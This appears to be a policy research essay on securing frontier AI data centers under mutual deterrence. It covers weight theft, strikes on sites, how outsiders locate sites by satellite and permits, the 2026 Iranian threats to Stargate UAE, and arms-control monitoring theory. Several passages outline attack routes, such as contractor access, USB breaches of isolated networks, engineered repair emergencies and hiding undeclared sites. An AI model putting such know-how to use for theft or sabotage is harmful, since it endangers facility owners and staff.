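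Knowing who a site's contractors are can help a saboteur as well as a thief. Thieves who took customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into the systems of a firm that serviced its heating and air conditioning, and used that firm's access to get into Target's network. A data center depends far more on cooling than a shop does. An owner who discloses the name of the firm that maintains the cooling could help a rival steal the weights or overheat the chips.

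### How isolating the network changes the value of secrecy

The protection that an owner gets from secrecy about a site depends on how else a thief could get in. Suppose he can try a remote attack, with a chance *r* of success, and a close-access or insider operation, with a chance *c*. If the two are independent, then:

*chance of theft = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − c)*

Suppose further that secrecy about the site's interior and staff cuts *c* from 20 percent to 10 percent. If the network is weak and *r* is 80 percent, the overall chance of theft falls only from 84 to 82 percent. If the network is strong and *r* is 5 percent, it falls from 24 to 14.5 percent, a reduction nearly five times as large. These numbers are invented, but a given cut in *c* always reduces the overall chance of theft in proportion to 1 − *r*. The example may understate the effect, because thieves who fail over the network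 will probably put more money and people into the remaining routes, so *c* would rise as *r* fell.

Hendrycks and Khoja's description of lax security suggests that the network is still the easier way into most AI companies. While that is so, hiding a site's address does almost nothing to prevent theft. Hiding it would matter more if companies adopted the design that Thiergart and colleagues propose, assuming that theft by a superpower is worth resisting at all. In that design, the network for developing and training the most sensitive models has no connection to the outside world. Systems that handle the weights directly sit in a "Weight Enclave", an inner network that runs only software the company has tested and cryptographically signed.

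Hardware at the edge of the enclave also limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a speed, but at one megabit per second, which is enough for a good deal of text, sending one terabyte takes about three months, and a frontier model may occupy several terabytes. At that speed, a thief who had taken over the whole network would have to steal data undetected for months. Someone inside the building could carry the same terabyte out on a drive in his pocket if he got past the guards and his colleagues.

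RAND's catalog of 38 attack methods reflects this shift. Twenty are attacks on software, passwords, access controls or the AI model itself, which a thief can usually begin from far away. The other 18 depend on physical presence, insiders, suppliers, or some unusual way of reaching data, such as picking up stray signals. Isolation prevents a thief from starting with the first twenty, but they remain useful because he still needs flaws in the software inside after smuggling in malicious code. The next table uses the same personal classification to count the methods in each group for which a piece of site information is necessary or helpful.

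| Kind of information | Of the 20 mostly remote methods | Of the other 18 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 | 10 |
| Layout | 14 | 11 |
| Staffing | 5 | 9 |

Staffing matters about twice as often in the second group. Layout matters about equally in both, but a remote thief wants the network diagram, whereas someone who has to go to the site wants to know the guards' routines and where the machines are.

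Location changes the most when the network is isolated, going from no use to some use in more than half of the methods. Isolation therefore gives an owner a new reason to hide the address. The reason is fairly weak, because knowing the address only gets an intruder to the fence, and a building with its own substation is hard to hide from a state that is looking for it. An owner who could keep only one of the three secret would do better to choose the layout or the staff.

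Isolation is also less complete in practice than intended. Many secret government networks run automatic tests of whether they are cut off from the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. The security company ESET identified 17 sets of malicious software that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. Remote attacks on an isolated site would therefore still be possible, and *r* would not fall to zero.

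Repair work is one of the weak points. RAND warns that an attacker may disrupt an important service in the hope that staff will hurriedly connect outside equipment to a system that is supposed to stay isolated. At SL5 it therefore expects a company to refuse such connections even during a critical failure. Under MAIM deterrence, a rival who sabotages a project may also create the kind of emergency that helps him steal from it, and he will gain more if he knows how the operators usually restore service.

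### Fewer people with access

Strong security also changes which staff are worth approaching. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply over how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A small group is easier to vet and monitor, but a rival who learns the members' names also has fewer people to sort through when choosing whom to bribe or threaten, perhaps thirty instead of three thousand.

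Thiergart and colleagues try to make any one of these people less useful to a spy. They divide staff into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. Operations on the weights require two authorized people. Staff with more access undergo deeper background checks and closer monitoring, and must report foreign contacts and travel. A thief would then have to recruit two people who know each other's work, or one who can deceive the other, so knowing who works with whom and on which shifts becomes more useful.

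The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough. Companies can't use all the records that a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need government help, possibly through classified contracts or new laws. While vetting remains uncertain, companies have good reason not to publish the names of people with access. RAND's measures for SL5 include personal protection for executives and for anyone who handles sensitive material, and these people are easier to protect if the adversary hasn't identified them.

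The names of a data center's staff would help a thief reach the model weights but are less useful for stealing algorithmic insights. Many of the people who understand the techniques may never go near the chips, since the network that Thiergart and colleagues describe can include offices elsewhere, such as in San Francisco.

Algorithmic insights are valuable enough to justify a separate effort to steal them. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, about every eight months, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance. Limiting outgoing data does not protect what researchers know. Workshop participants consistently ranked human spying as the most serious threat to this knowledge, and they worried about both recruited agents and employees who say too much at conferences or in casual conversation. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalization,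 which lets each person learn only part of the whole. A chart showing which researcher belongs to which compartment would undo some of this protection, so it deserves more secrecy than any building's address.

### One building for each enclave

Thiergart and colleagues require each Weight Enclave to sit in a single facility. A company may set up enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly by network. To move more data than the outgoing limit allows, it must send encrypted drives. This is meant to prevent theft, since every long-distance connection gives a state another place to try to intercept the weights. The draft lists as an open question whether such connections can ever be secure enough, even with two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers.

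This rule is meant to protect against theft, but it could also make a project easier for an informed rival to strike. Training a large model across several sites requires them to exchange a great deal of data, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their limit. They mention one speculative alternative, in which sites would train separately and synchronize once a day by physical delivery. If that doesn't work, a company that follows the draft has to run its most important training in one building. In the earlier eight-site example, a rival who knew which building that was would be certain to succeed.

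The single-facility rule makes it easier to stop a training run than to destroy a finished model, because the company may still keep a copy of the weights in a second enclave. The rule also means that weights travel between enclaves on small, portable drives. A thief would want to know the drives' schedule and route, though a missile crew would have no use for that information.

The rule also gives thieves and strikers a common interest in knowing what each site is used for. While weights are accessible over a network, a hacker doesn't need to know which building holds them. Once they are in an isolated enclave, a thief has to get a person into the right building, just as a striker has to aim at it. A thief who has one agent to place and picks among the eight sites at random has a one-in-eight chance of choosing the site with the enclave. With a reliable label, he is certain to choose the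 right one. The fact that helps a striker most therefore also helps a thief, but only when the owner's network security is very good.

Adopting the whole draft would also make covert sabotage harder, which is one of the draft's aims. Unlike RAND's security levels, the draft also covers the integrity and availability of the models, and Thiergart and colleagues expect rival states to try to prevent others from having such systems. They would let a company choose which parts of ICD 705 to apply, depending on whether it mainly fears theft of weights and keys or also sabotage and the theft of research. A company under a vulnerability agreement could in principle choose the narrower set, but the isolated network, signed software and two-person rule would still keep out saboteurs as well as thieves. None of the draft's construction rules requires a building to withstand an explosion, so this protection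 would not extend to missiles.

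## How much about AI sites is already public

How much an owner would reveal by declaring a site depends on what is already public. For many of the biggest American AI data centers, anyone can look up the town, the owner and a fair estimate of the number of chips. Less is public about Chinese sites, and very little is public about what happens inside any of these sites.

### How outsiders find and measure a data center

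Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, keeps what is probably the most detailed public list of large AI data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts usually start from a written clue, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in someone else's database. For example, the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They knew the county, so they searched satellite images of it, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They find other sites by accident, as when they came across new Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for a Meta data center in a business park.

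From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse or factory, apart from its outdoor equipment. The chips give off so much heat that the cooling units, boxes with large fans on top, are usually outside or on the roof. Backup generators stand beside the building, and a substation connects the site to the grid. In China the substation is often inside its own building, but the cables coming out of it are still visible.

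Many of the missing details are in permit documents. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, and many local governments publish the documents online. These list the number and power of the generators, and often include the owner's name, the address, the number of planned buildings and blueprints. Companies also publish details themselves. The developer Crusoe published the power capacity and chip count of a site in Abilene, Texas, that belongs to Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Elon Musk has posted several times about his company's Colossus data centers.

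To estimate a site's size, Epoch's analysts can count its cooling units. Nearly all the power that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity limits how many chips can run:

*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts of cooling by the industry's usual conversion.

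The analysts then divide the IT power by the power each chip and its share of the server need. If they don't know the chip type, they infer it from what the owner had acquired about three months earlier. They express the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

Epoch estimates that about 80 percent of its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between 700 and 1,400. The cooling model's predictions have been between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other evidence, but the analysts tuned the model to those values after finding larger errors, so the comparison isn't an independent test. The analysts can also misidentify equipment. They first calculated 1,500 megawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size,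 because they had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Such errors matter to an investor, but someone planning a strike only needs to know roughly which sites are large.

### Coverage of the United States and China

Epoch AI's list of sites has grown quickly. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presented 13 American sites in November 2025, with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Its *AI data centers* lists 86 sites with 44 percent of capacity for September 2026. By the end of November, Epoch AI was tracking 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. In early December it estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

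The sites that Epoch AI leaves out are not necessarily hidden. Epoch mostly excludes sites that opened before 2024, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a threshold for inclusion of roughly 100 megawatts at full size, with a lower one outside the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images, for a model of data center activity that it sells to companies. A government with its own satellites and spies presumably knows more than either organization, so Epoch's coverage is better treated as a minimum for what a rival state can find out.

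The ranking changes fast. In September 2026 Epoch put Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, first with about 946 megawatts. By November 6 Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, had overtaken it with 1,037. By the end of that month Colossus 2 was ahead again with 1,246. The table compares the three largest American sites with two of the Chinese sites on the list. The last column shows each site's computing capacity per megawatt.

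| Site | Country | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle | United States | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | 221 | 123,000 | 557 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch's data, counts only three Chinese sites among the 86 on the list and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources, so the count is a poor measure of how much China has built. This is partly because the permit information that local governments publish varies a good deal between countries.

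When Epoch does cover a Chinese site, it does so in impressive detail. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when crews began clearing land after an official ceremony. By June 2025 one building was finished, and colored smears on the satellite image showed that some of its fans were turning. In May 2026 similar smears and a row of parked cars indicated that another building was running. A local government notice showed that a third building had passed its completion filing in September. Epoch lists only seven high-resolution images of the site.

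Two other sites in the region show the limits of this method. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) gives a fairly precise size for a campus but names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as its possible user. DeepSeek plans a data center of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab, which might start running in late 2027. DeepSeek has not announced the plan, so The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relies on people familiar with the project. Leaks can evidently reveal a site long before it opens, but outsiders can't count on getting them.

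An exchange of addresses between the two countries would therefore be uneven. China could find most large American sites in public sources, while the American public record contains few Chinese ones. How much the American government would learn depends on what its intelligence services already know, which is not public.

### The attacks in the Gulf and the threat to Stargate UAE

The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026, tested how much protection an unpublished location gives. On March 1, Iranian drones attacked Amazon's data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes this as the first time a state had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in a military campaign. Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates cloud region went offline for more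 than 24 hours. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that banks, ride-hailing platforms and payment services across the Gulf had trouble for over a day. Amazon waived its customers' fees in the region for all of March. Its services there had still not fully recovered in September, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps then declared 18 American technology companies legitimate targets. On April 2 Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, which Dubai's media office denied the same day. On April 3 an officer named Ebrahim Zolfaghari appeared in a video threatening Stargate UAE, the campus that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other American partners. Most reports describe him as a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards, but w.media's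 *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* identifies him as the spokesman of a military headquarters, Khatam al-Anbiya. Iran would attack the campus if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities.

The video showed the site from above with the words "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." Two people familiar with the project confirmed that Iran had the right location, which had not been publicly known, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times.

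It is doubtful that Google had hidden anything. The Next Web describes the video's opening shot as a blurred satellite view, while Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026) describes a zoom into Google Maps that ends on an apparently empty patch of desert. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* explains that mapping companies typically censor a sensitive site by blurring it or sloppily painting over it, which draws attention to it, and that other platforms often show the same place clearly. If Tom's Hardware describes the video correctly, the image more likely predates construction, which began only in 2025, but neither outlet established whether Google had altered it.

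Whatever the reason for the empty map, it didn't protect the site. Iran, a regional power at war, found a campus whose owners had not announced its address, and found it before the first chips were due to come online. That is good evidence that an owner can't hide a gigawatt site from a determined state just by not announcing its address. It is weaker evidence that satellites can find such sites, because it isn't clear how Iran first learned where to look. An informer or a leaked document could have revealed the location, and a satellite image would then only have confirmed it.

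The Emirates have since begun revising the 5-gigawatt project that starts with Stargate UAE, six people told Reuters. The project was to fill a single campus of 26 square kilometers, but four of them expected it to become a network of sites across the country. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the facilities with the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

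Officials began this review soon after the first missiles and drones arrived, before the video appeared, so the attacks seem to have mattered more than the exposure of the address. But the case shows how a strike, or a credible threat of one, pushes an owner to harden a site in ways that a vulnerability agreement would forbid.

### Limits on satellite images during the war

Meanwhile, American satellite companies restricted access to their images of the region. Planet Labs, one of the two largest, first held back new images for 96 hours. On March 10, Arana (2026) reported in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* that Planet had extended the delay to two weeks, and that its main competitor, Vantor, was also delaying or blocking images. On April 4, the day after the Stargate video, Shakil (2026) reported that Planet would withhold its images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely.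 Planet told customers that the American government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same, but Vantor said the government had not contacted it, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using the images as "tactical leverage". But the limits could hardly have hidden a construction site, because Planet's indefinite hold covered images taken since March 9, and work on Stargate UAE had started the year before. A request from Washington also does not bind companies in other countries. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) quotes Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, as saying that older images still help to work out where something is. Investigators did lose the ability to confirm quickly what a strike had done.

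An attacker has the same difficulty. A data center stays where it is, so last year's image is enough to target it, but only a recent one shows whether the cooling units are still running. Restrictions on new images may therefore make it harder for a state without its own satellites to judge whether it has disabled a project, but do less to stop it from finding the site. That uncertainty could lead an attacker to stop too early, or to strike again to be sure.

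The German broadcaster DW reported that fabricated satellite images increasingly filled the gap left by the restrictions, often to promote one side's account of the war. AI tools make it trivial to add destruction to a real picture from a public map. A state that relied on public images to judge a rival's data centers would have to consider that the images might be doctored. The Federation of American Scientists also worries that artificial imagery could replace blurring as a way to hide sensitive sites, because a plausible landscape attracts less attention than a blurred patch. Neither problem would affect a state with its own satellites.

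SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on July 5 that Planet had quietly lifted its restrictions that summer. They had lasted about four months and covered one region in wartime. A government could request similar restrictions for its AI sites in peacetime, but images already in circulation would remain, and the request would show which areas it considered sensitive.

### What outsiders still can't see

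A site's address is often public, at least for big American sites, but most other facts about it are not. The public part of a site's layout is mostly outside the walls. Satellite images show the cooling units, generators and substations, and permits can add their number and capacity. Someone planning to attack the power or cooling can therefore learn a good deal even if the company discloses nothing. A thief would care more about the networks, the guards' routines and the machines that hold the weights, which don't appear in these sources, except possibly in the blueprints in some permit files. A company that wants to keep its floor plan secret therefore has reason to check what its builders have filed with the county.

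Public evidence shows only roughly what a site is used for. At Horinger, Epoch could tell that two zones had enough cooling for AI work and a third did not. That helps a rival rule out ordinary data centers, but it doesn't show which model runs in the others. Epoch points out that a single data center can handle many workloads at once or serve several users, and that cloud providers' contracts to rent capacity to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are often secret. Even a perfect estimate of a site's size wouldn't show who uses it or how much of it they use.

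The names and public descriptions of some sites help a rival guess what they are used for. A rival that wanted to stop OpenAI's most advanced project would begin with the Stargate data centers, and VNET has described its campus in Ulanqab as built for large language models and for training. In the earlier eight-site example, such clues might rule out a few sites but leave the rest indistinguishable. They also don't help a rival find a project that the owner moves to a building with another company's name on it.

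The location of the weights is even harder to observe. Training a frontier model takes more electricity than a small city uses, but the finished weights are a file that can be stored without a cooling tower. An analyst can guess that copies exist wherever a company serves many customers, though unused backup copies could be almost anywhere.

Satellite images reveal hardly anything about staff beyond the cars in the parking lot, but other sources reveal more, particularly about contractors. For example, one construction company has publicly discussed its part in building Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Firms like to advertise prestigious projects, and employees presumably mention theirs on professional networking sites. This information can give a spy a starting point, though it doesn't identify the few people with access to the model weights.

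### Whether an undeclared data center could stay hidden

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim in their proposal for MAIM that undeclared data centers are easy to detect. If so, a state would gain little by leaving a site off its declaration, and rivals could rely on the list. Epoch's work supports the claim for large sites that nobody tries to hide. At Horinger, 20 months passed between clearing the land and running the first building, so a rival who photographed the area every few months would have had plenty of warning.

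But the sites on Epoch's list are a poor sample for judging concealment. Epoch learned of most of them because someone had announced them, reported on them or applied for a permit. At Horinger, the builders held a ceremony. A state that wanted to hide a data center would suppress those clues, and analysts would then have to search a whole country from above instead of one county. Epoch accepts that it will miss sites so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them. Intelligence services have other ways to find a site, such as intercepted messages, informers and records of chip sales, but it is far from certain how well these would work against a deliberately hidden data center.

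Builders can make a site harder to measure from outside by hiding its cooling. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch's cooling model can't measure them, yet they can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Amazon presumably didn't choose the design for secrecy. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips get denser and hotter, so this gap in measurement may close by itself. But a builder who cared more about secrecy than cost could still avoid visible fans by spreading the same chips over a larger building.

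Developers could also make sites harder to find by keeping each one small, since Epoch finds data centers below 100 megawatts harder to discover. With as much computing capacity per megawatt as Colossus 2, a 100-megawatt site could hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire Horinger campus does now, and 13 such sites would match Colossus 2. With the chips used at Horinger, each site would hold about 48,000, and matching Colossus 2 would take 31 sites. They would cost about $118 billion, based on Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. China's weaker chips therefore make it considerably harder for China than for the United States to hide a leading project.

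If a rival had an 80 percent chance of finding each of 13 hidden sites, and the chances were independent, it would almost certainly find at least one and so learn that a secret program exists. But it would have only a 5.5 percent chance of finding all 13, and on average it would miss between two and three. If the project could continue at any remaining site, the rival would have reason to be alarmed but would probably not know enough to stop it. In reality the chances would not be independent, because one defector with a list could expose every site, or one good method of disguise could protect them all.

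Small sites also fall behind. Epoch finds that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A 100-megawatt site has about 8 percent of Colossus 2's IT power today and, if that growth continues, would have about 2 percent of the record holder's in 20 months. A state's project hidden in small buildings may therefore have no chance of leading. This is probably the best argument that secret data centers don't matter much. It is weaker if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach that level. If they continue to do so, a small hidden site would eventually be able to do what only a giant one can do now.

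Going underground protects a site from missiles better than from discovery. The Straits Times reports that companies in the United States, China and Europe have already built data centers in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers, so Hendrycks and Khoja are right only that building underground is difficult, and perhaps only for the largest sites. A buried data center still needs power and has to get rid of its heat, and excavation takes time and leaves traces. People may also reveal the plans, as when six people told a news agency about changes the Emirates were making quietly. A rival would then know where the site was but lack a weapon that could reach it, so burial would lower the chance of disabling the project mainly by making the site harder to destroy.

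The easiest place to hide an undeclared project may be a publicly known data center, because its fans, generators and substation already have an innocent explanation. An owner could use a few halls for secret training while the rest served customers, and satellite images would show the same building as before. Detecting the project would require design checks like those mentioned earlier, or access to the electricity records or the staff.

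## Weighing the gain in deterrence against the risk of theft

Inspections or internal records that could reveal a secret training run inside a known data center would also teach a rival much else about the site. States faced the same problem with weapons before AI, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider it the main obstacle to arms control. Their model shows when two rivals can agree on monitoring, but it needs some changes to fit a vulnerability agreement because it treats exposure to attack only as a disadvantage.

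### Why rivals refuse monitoring

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Coe and Vaynman find this puzzling, because two rivals could negotiate the outcome their arms would bring about and keep the money. Fear of secret cheating seems to explain why they don't. But a state can prove it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect it, so something must keep states from allowing inspections.

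The model has two states. B may try to arm, and A wants to prevent this. They bargain over a dispute in an unlimited series of rounds, each with four steps:

1. A offers a settlement or takes a costly action against B, such as an invasion, a limited strike or an arms buildup of its own. A costly action ends the game.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
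3. If B accepts, it decides whether to pay for a secret attempt to arm, which has a fixed chance of success.
4. A successful attempt is immediately obvious to A. If the attempt fails, A has some chance of detecting it, and that chance is higher if B is open to monitoring.

Monitoring can show A whether B is arming, but it can also reveal facts that would help A in a conflict, such as the weak points of a base. If it showed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could accept enough monitoring to make cheating pointless without losing anything.

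Without a deal, B tries to arm and stays closed to keep its advantages in a conflict. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B isn't staying closed to conceal its intentions, since A already expects it to arm. By the same logic, a state that closes its data centers to foreigners isn't necessarily hiding a bid for superintelligence.

### Too little transparency and too much

For a deal to hold, B must expect to lose by cheating. Leaving out the lower weight that the model gives to future rounds, the condition is:

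*chance of losing the deal × value of the deal to B ≥ chance of success × gain from being armed − cost of the attempt*

B loses the deal if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the result, or if it fails and A detects it. Suppose that an attempt costs B 1 point and has a 10 percent chance of gaining it 30 points, and that the deal is worth 4 points to B. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2 points, so cheating must carry at least a 50 percent chance of losing the deal to deter B. Successful attempts contribute 10 of those 50 percentage points, and detected failures must contribute the other 40. Since 90 percent of attempts fail, A must detect about 44 percent of the failures.

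A must also prefer the deal to an attack. Suppose the deal is worth 50 points to A and an attack on a closed B is worth 40. If every ten percentage points of detection also reveal enough about B's forces to make an attack worth 1 point more, then an attack is worth 44.4 points at the 44 percent detection A needs, and A keeps the deal. If every ten percentage points make an attack worth 3 points more, A will prefer to attack once detection exceeds 33 percent. No level of transparency then works, because A can't trust B below 44 percent and B can't trust A above 33 percent. Better terms for A would reduce its temptation to attack, but they would make the deal worth less to B and so increase the detection A needs.

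Coe and Vaynman call the minimum the transparency requirement and the maximum the security requirement. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, the two states can't make any deal that depends on B's cooperation. They can still make a deal if A's own satellites and spies can detect enough, because B then reveals nothing new.

How quickly added transparency becomes dangerous depends partly on what other secrets are kept at the same site. The most important AI data centers are easier to monitor because they are large and few. But monitoring them is becoming riskier because the chips a rival might want to count are increasingly housed in the same building as the model weights it might want to steal.

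### The test against three arms races

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three cases that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers were enough to catch a serious violation. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain opposed inspections because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

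The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but did limit missiles in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. The two countries accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles in 1987, after negotiators found less revealing procedures. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War because Saddam Hussein feared that they would help the United States overthrow him.

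The cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them and had to judge from documents how dangerous each government thought monitoring was. A skeptic could call them well-researched illustrations rather than tests of the theory. The British case is still a useful warning, because Britain had weakness to hide. A state that is behind in AI may keep its sites secret to hide how few chips it has, and a rival could easily think it is hiding a leading project.

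### Monitoring that also improves spying

Better technology may make agreements easier by making cheating easier to detect. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether it does depends on whether a state can use the technology without the other's consent, whether it can show exactly what it has collected, and whether the technology also helps the other side to hide.

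Small satellites do well by this standard. They watch from outside a country's borders, so an agreement that relies on them exposes nothing that the rival couldn't photograph anyway. Vaynman adds that inspections don't give away a military base's location if satellite images already show it. The same should apply to a large data center. But she sees no way around the trade-off when a location is secret, because a rival can also use the inspectors' list of sites to pick targets.

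Drones that fly over the other side's territory by agreement are riskier because they can easily leave the permitted route. A human inspector's route is easier to control, but nobody can stop him from looking around or check afterward what he remembers. A fixed camera avoids this problem because its owner can point it at one door and limit its resolution.

Vaynman is most pessimistic about AI as a monitoring tool. The inspected state would not know what a rival's AI could infer from apparently harmless data, and the rival could hardly prove its system's limits without revealing how it worked. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take nearly the opposite view, proposing AI inspectors that would examine a project's code and commands on site and report only whether the project complied. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible, and think AI could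 do this better than humans, who might learn or leak too much.

The proposal would solve the problem of inspectors remembering what they see if both sides could verify the AI and erase it afterward. Vaynman objects that the verification itself might expose secrets. The two states could partly meet this objection by building the AI together from methods both already knew. But the AI would have to recognize a dangerous project without using either side's best techniques, and nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

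### Data centers as dual-use technology

Civilian uses further complicate this tradeoff. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, classify weapons technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration). A deal needs more monitoring when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Inspections are riskier when the technology is highly integrated, because inspectors see many things that have nothing to do with the deal.

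Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies in 29 episodes. During at least part of the period, five were widely used and had military uses that were hard to distinguish from civilian ones: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. They call this combination a "dead zone", in which almost no arms control agreements emerged. The exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, since the same plant can make fuel for reactors or bombs. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces, and many states accept inspections.

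They expect AI to fall into the dead zone. This is an extrapolation, because AI wasn't among the 24 technologies, and their rules exclude technologies that only enhance other weapons. Their expectation seems right for any agreement that required inspectors to judge the purpose of each training run, because the inspectors would have to look inside systems that might also hold the secrets of banks, hospitals and the armed forces.

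A ban on hardening data centers would be much easier to verify than a promise not to hide a project, which could look like any other cloud service. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data center underground can take three to five times as long as building a standard one. A huge underground site would take years to complete, and satellites could probably spot the excavation. Missile defenses around a data center have no ordinary commercial purpose. Rivals could therefore check much of the ban with their own satellites.

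Vaynman and Volpe attribute the missile agreements of the 1970s less to satellites than to a change in the rockets. Space rockets grew larger and kept using well-known launch sites, while military missiles moved into silos, so analysts could tell the two apart. If they are right, states could make AI easier to monitor by building training sites differently from those that serve customers. Owners would probably resist this because they could no longer switch a building from one use to the other.

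### Exposure to attack as the purpose

A vulnerability agreement gives each side the ability to disable the other's project, so each is supposed to learn where and how to strike. A state therefore can't refuse monitoring on the grounds that it makes an attack more effective, as it could in ordinary arms control, where an inspected state loses if its rival learns this.

However, the security requirement remains. The rival must be able to strike an owner who bids for dominance and must still prefer to leave other owners alone. Knowing a site's address helps the rival carry out such a strike, but it helps just as much with an unjustified attack on an owner who has made no such bid, which the rival might launch by mistake or to weaken a competitor.

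False alarms matter more under MAIM than in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the monitoring state never gets one. They note that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, because the monitored state might be punished even if it complied. Under MAIM, that punishment could be a missile attack on a data center used only to answer customers' questions.

Theft doesn't fit Coe and Vaynman's model well either. In the model, A attacks or arms to exploit what it has learned, and either action ends the deal. A thief can copy the weights and keep complying with the deal, perhaps without the owner noticing. The prospect of losing the deal therefore does little to deter theft, unless the owner can detect the theft and the agreement treats it as a breach.

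### A rule for each item of information

These changes lead to a rule that an owner can apply to each fact about a site. The owner should disclose the fact if:

*added chance of effective deterrence × its value > added chance of theft × its loss + added chance of unjustified attack × its loss*

Deterrence works if each state refrains from bidding for dominance because it expects the other to stop it. The added chances of deterrence and theft are relative to what the rival would know without disclosure. Declaring a site that the rival has already found adds almost nothing to the rival's ability to steal from it or strike it, but may still support deterrence a little, because each government then knows what the other knows. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly.

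Declaring what a site does tells other states much more that they don't already know than declaring where it is. According to Vaynman and Volpe, a senior American official argued in 1967 that a state can often find nuclear facilities on its own, but usually can't determine what happens inside them without inspections. The evidence from satellites and permits suggests the same is true of AI data centers.

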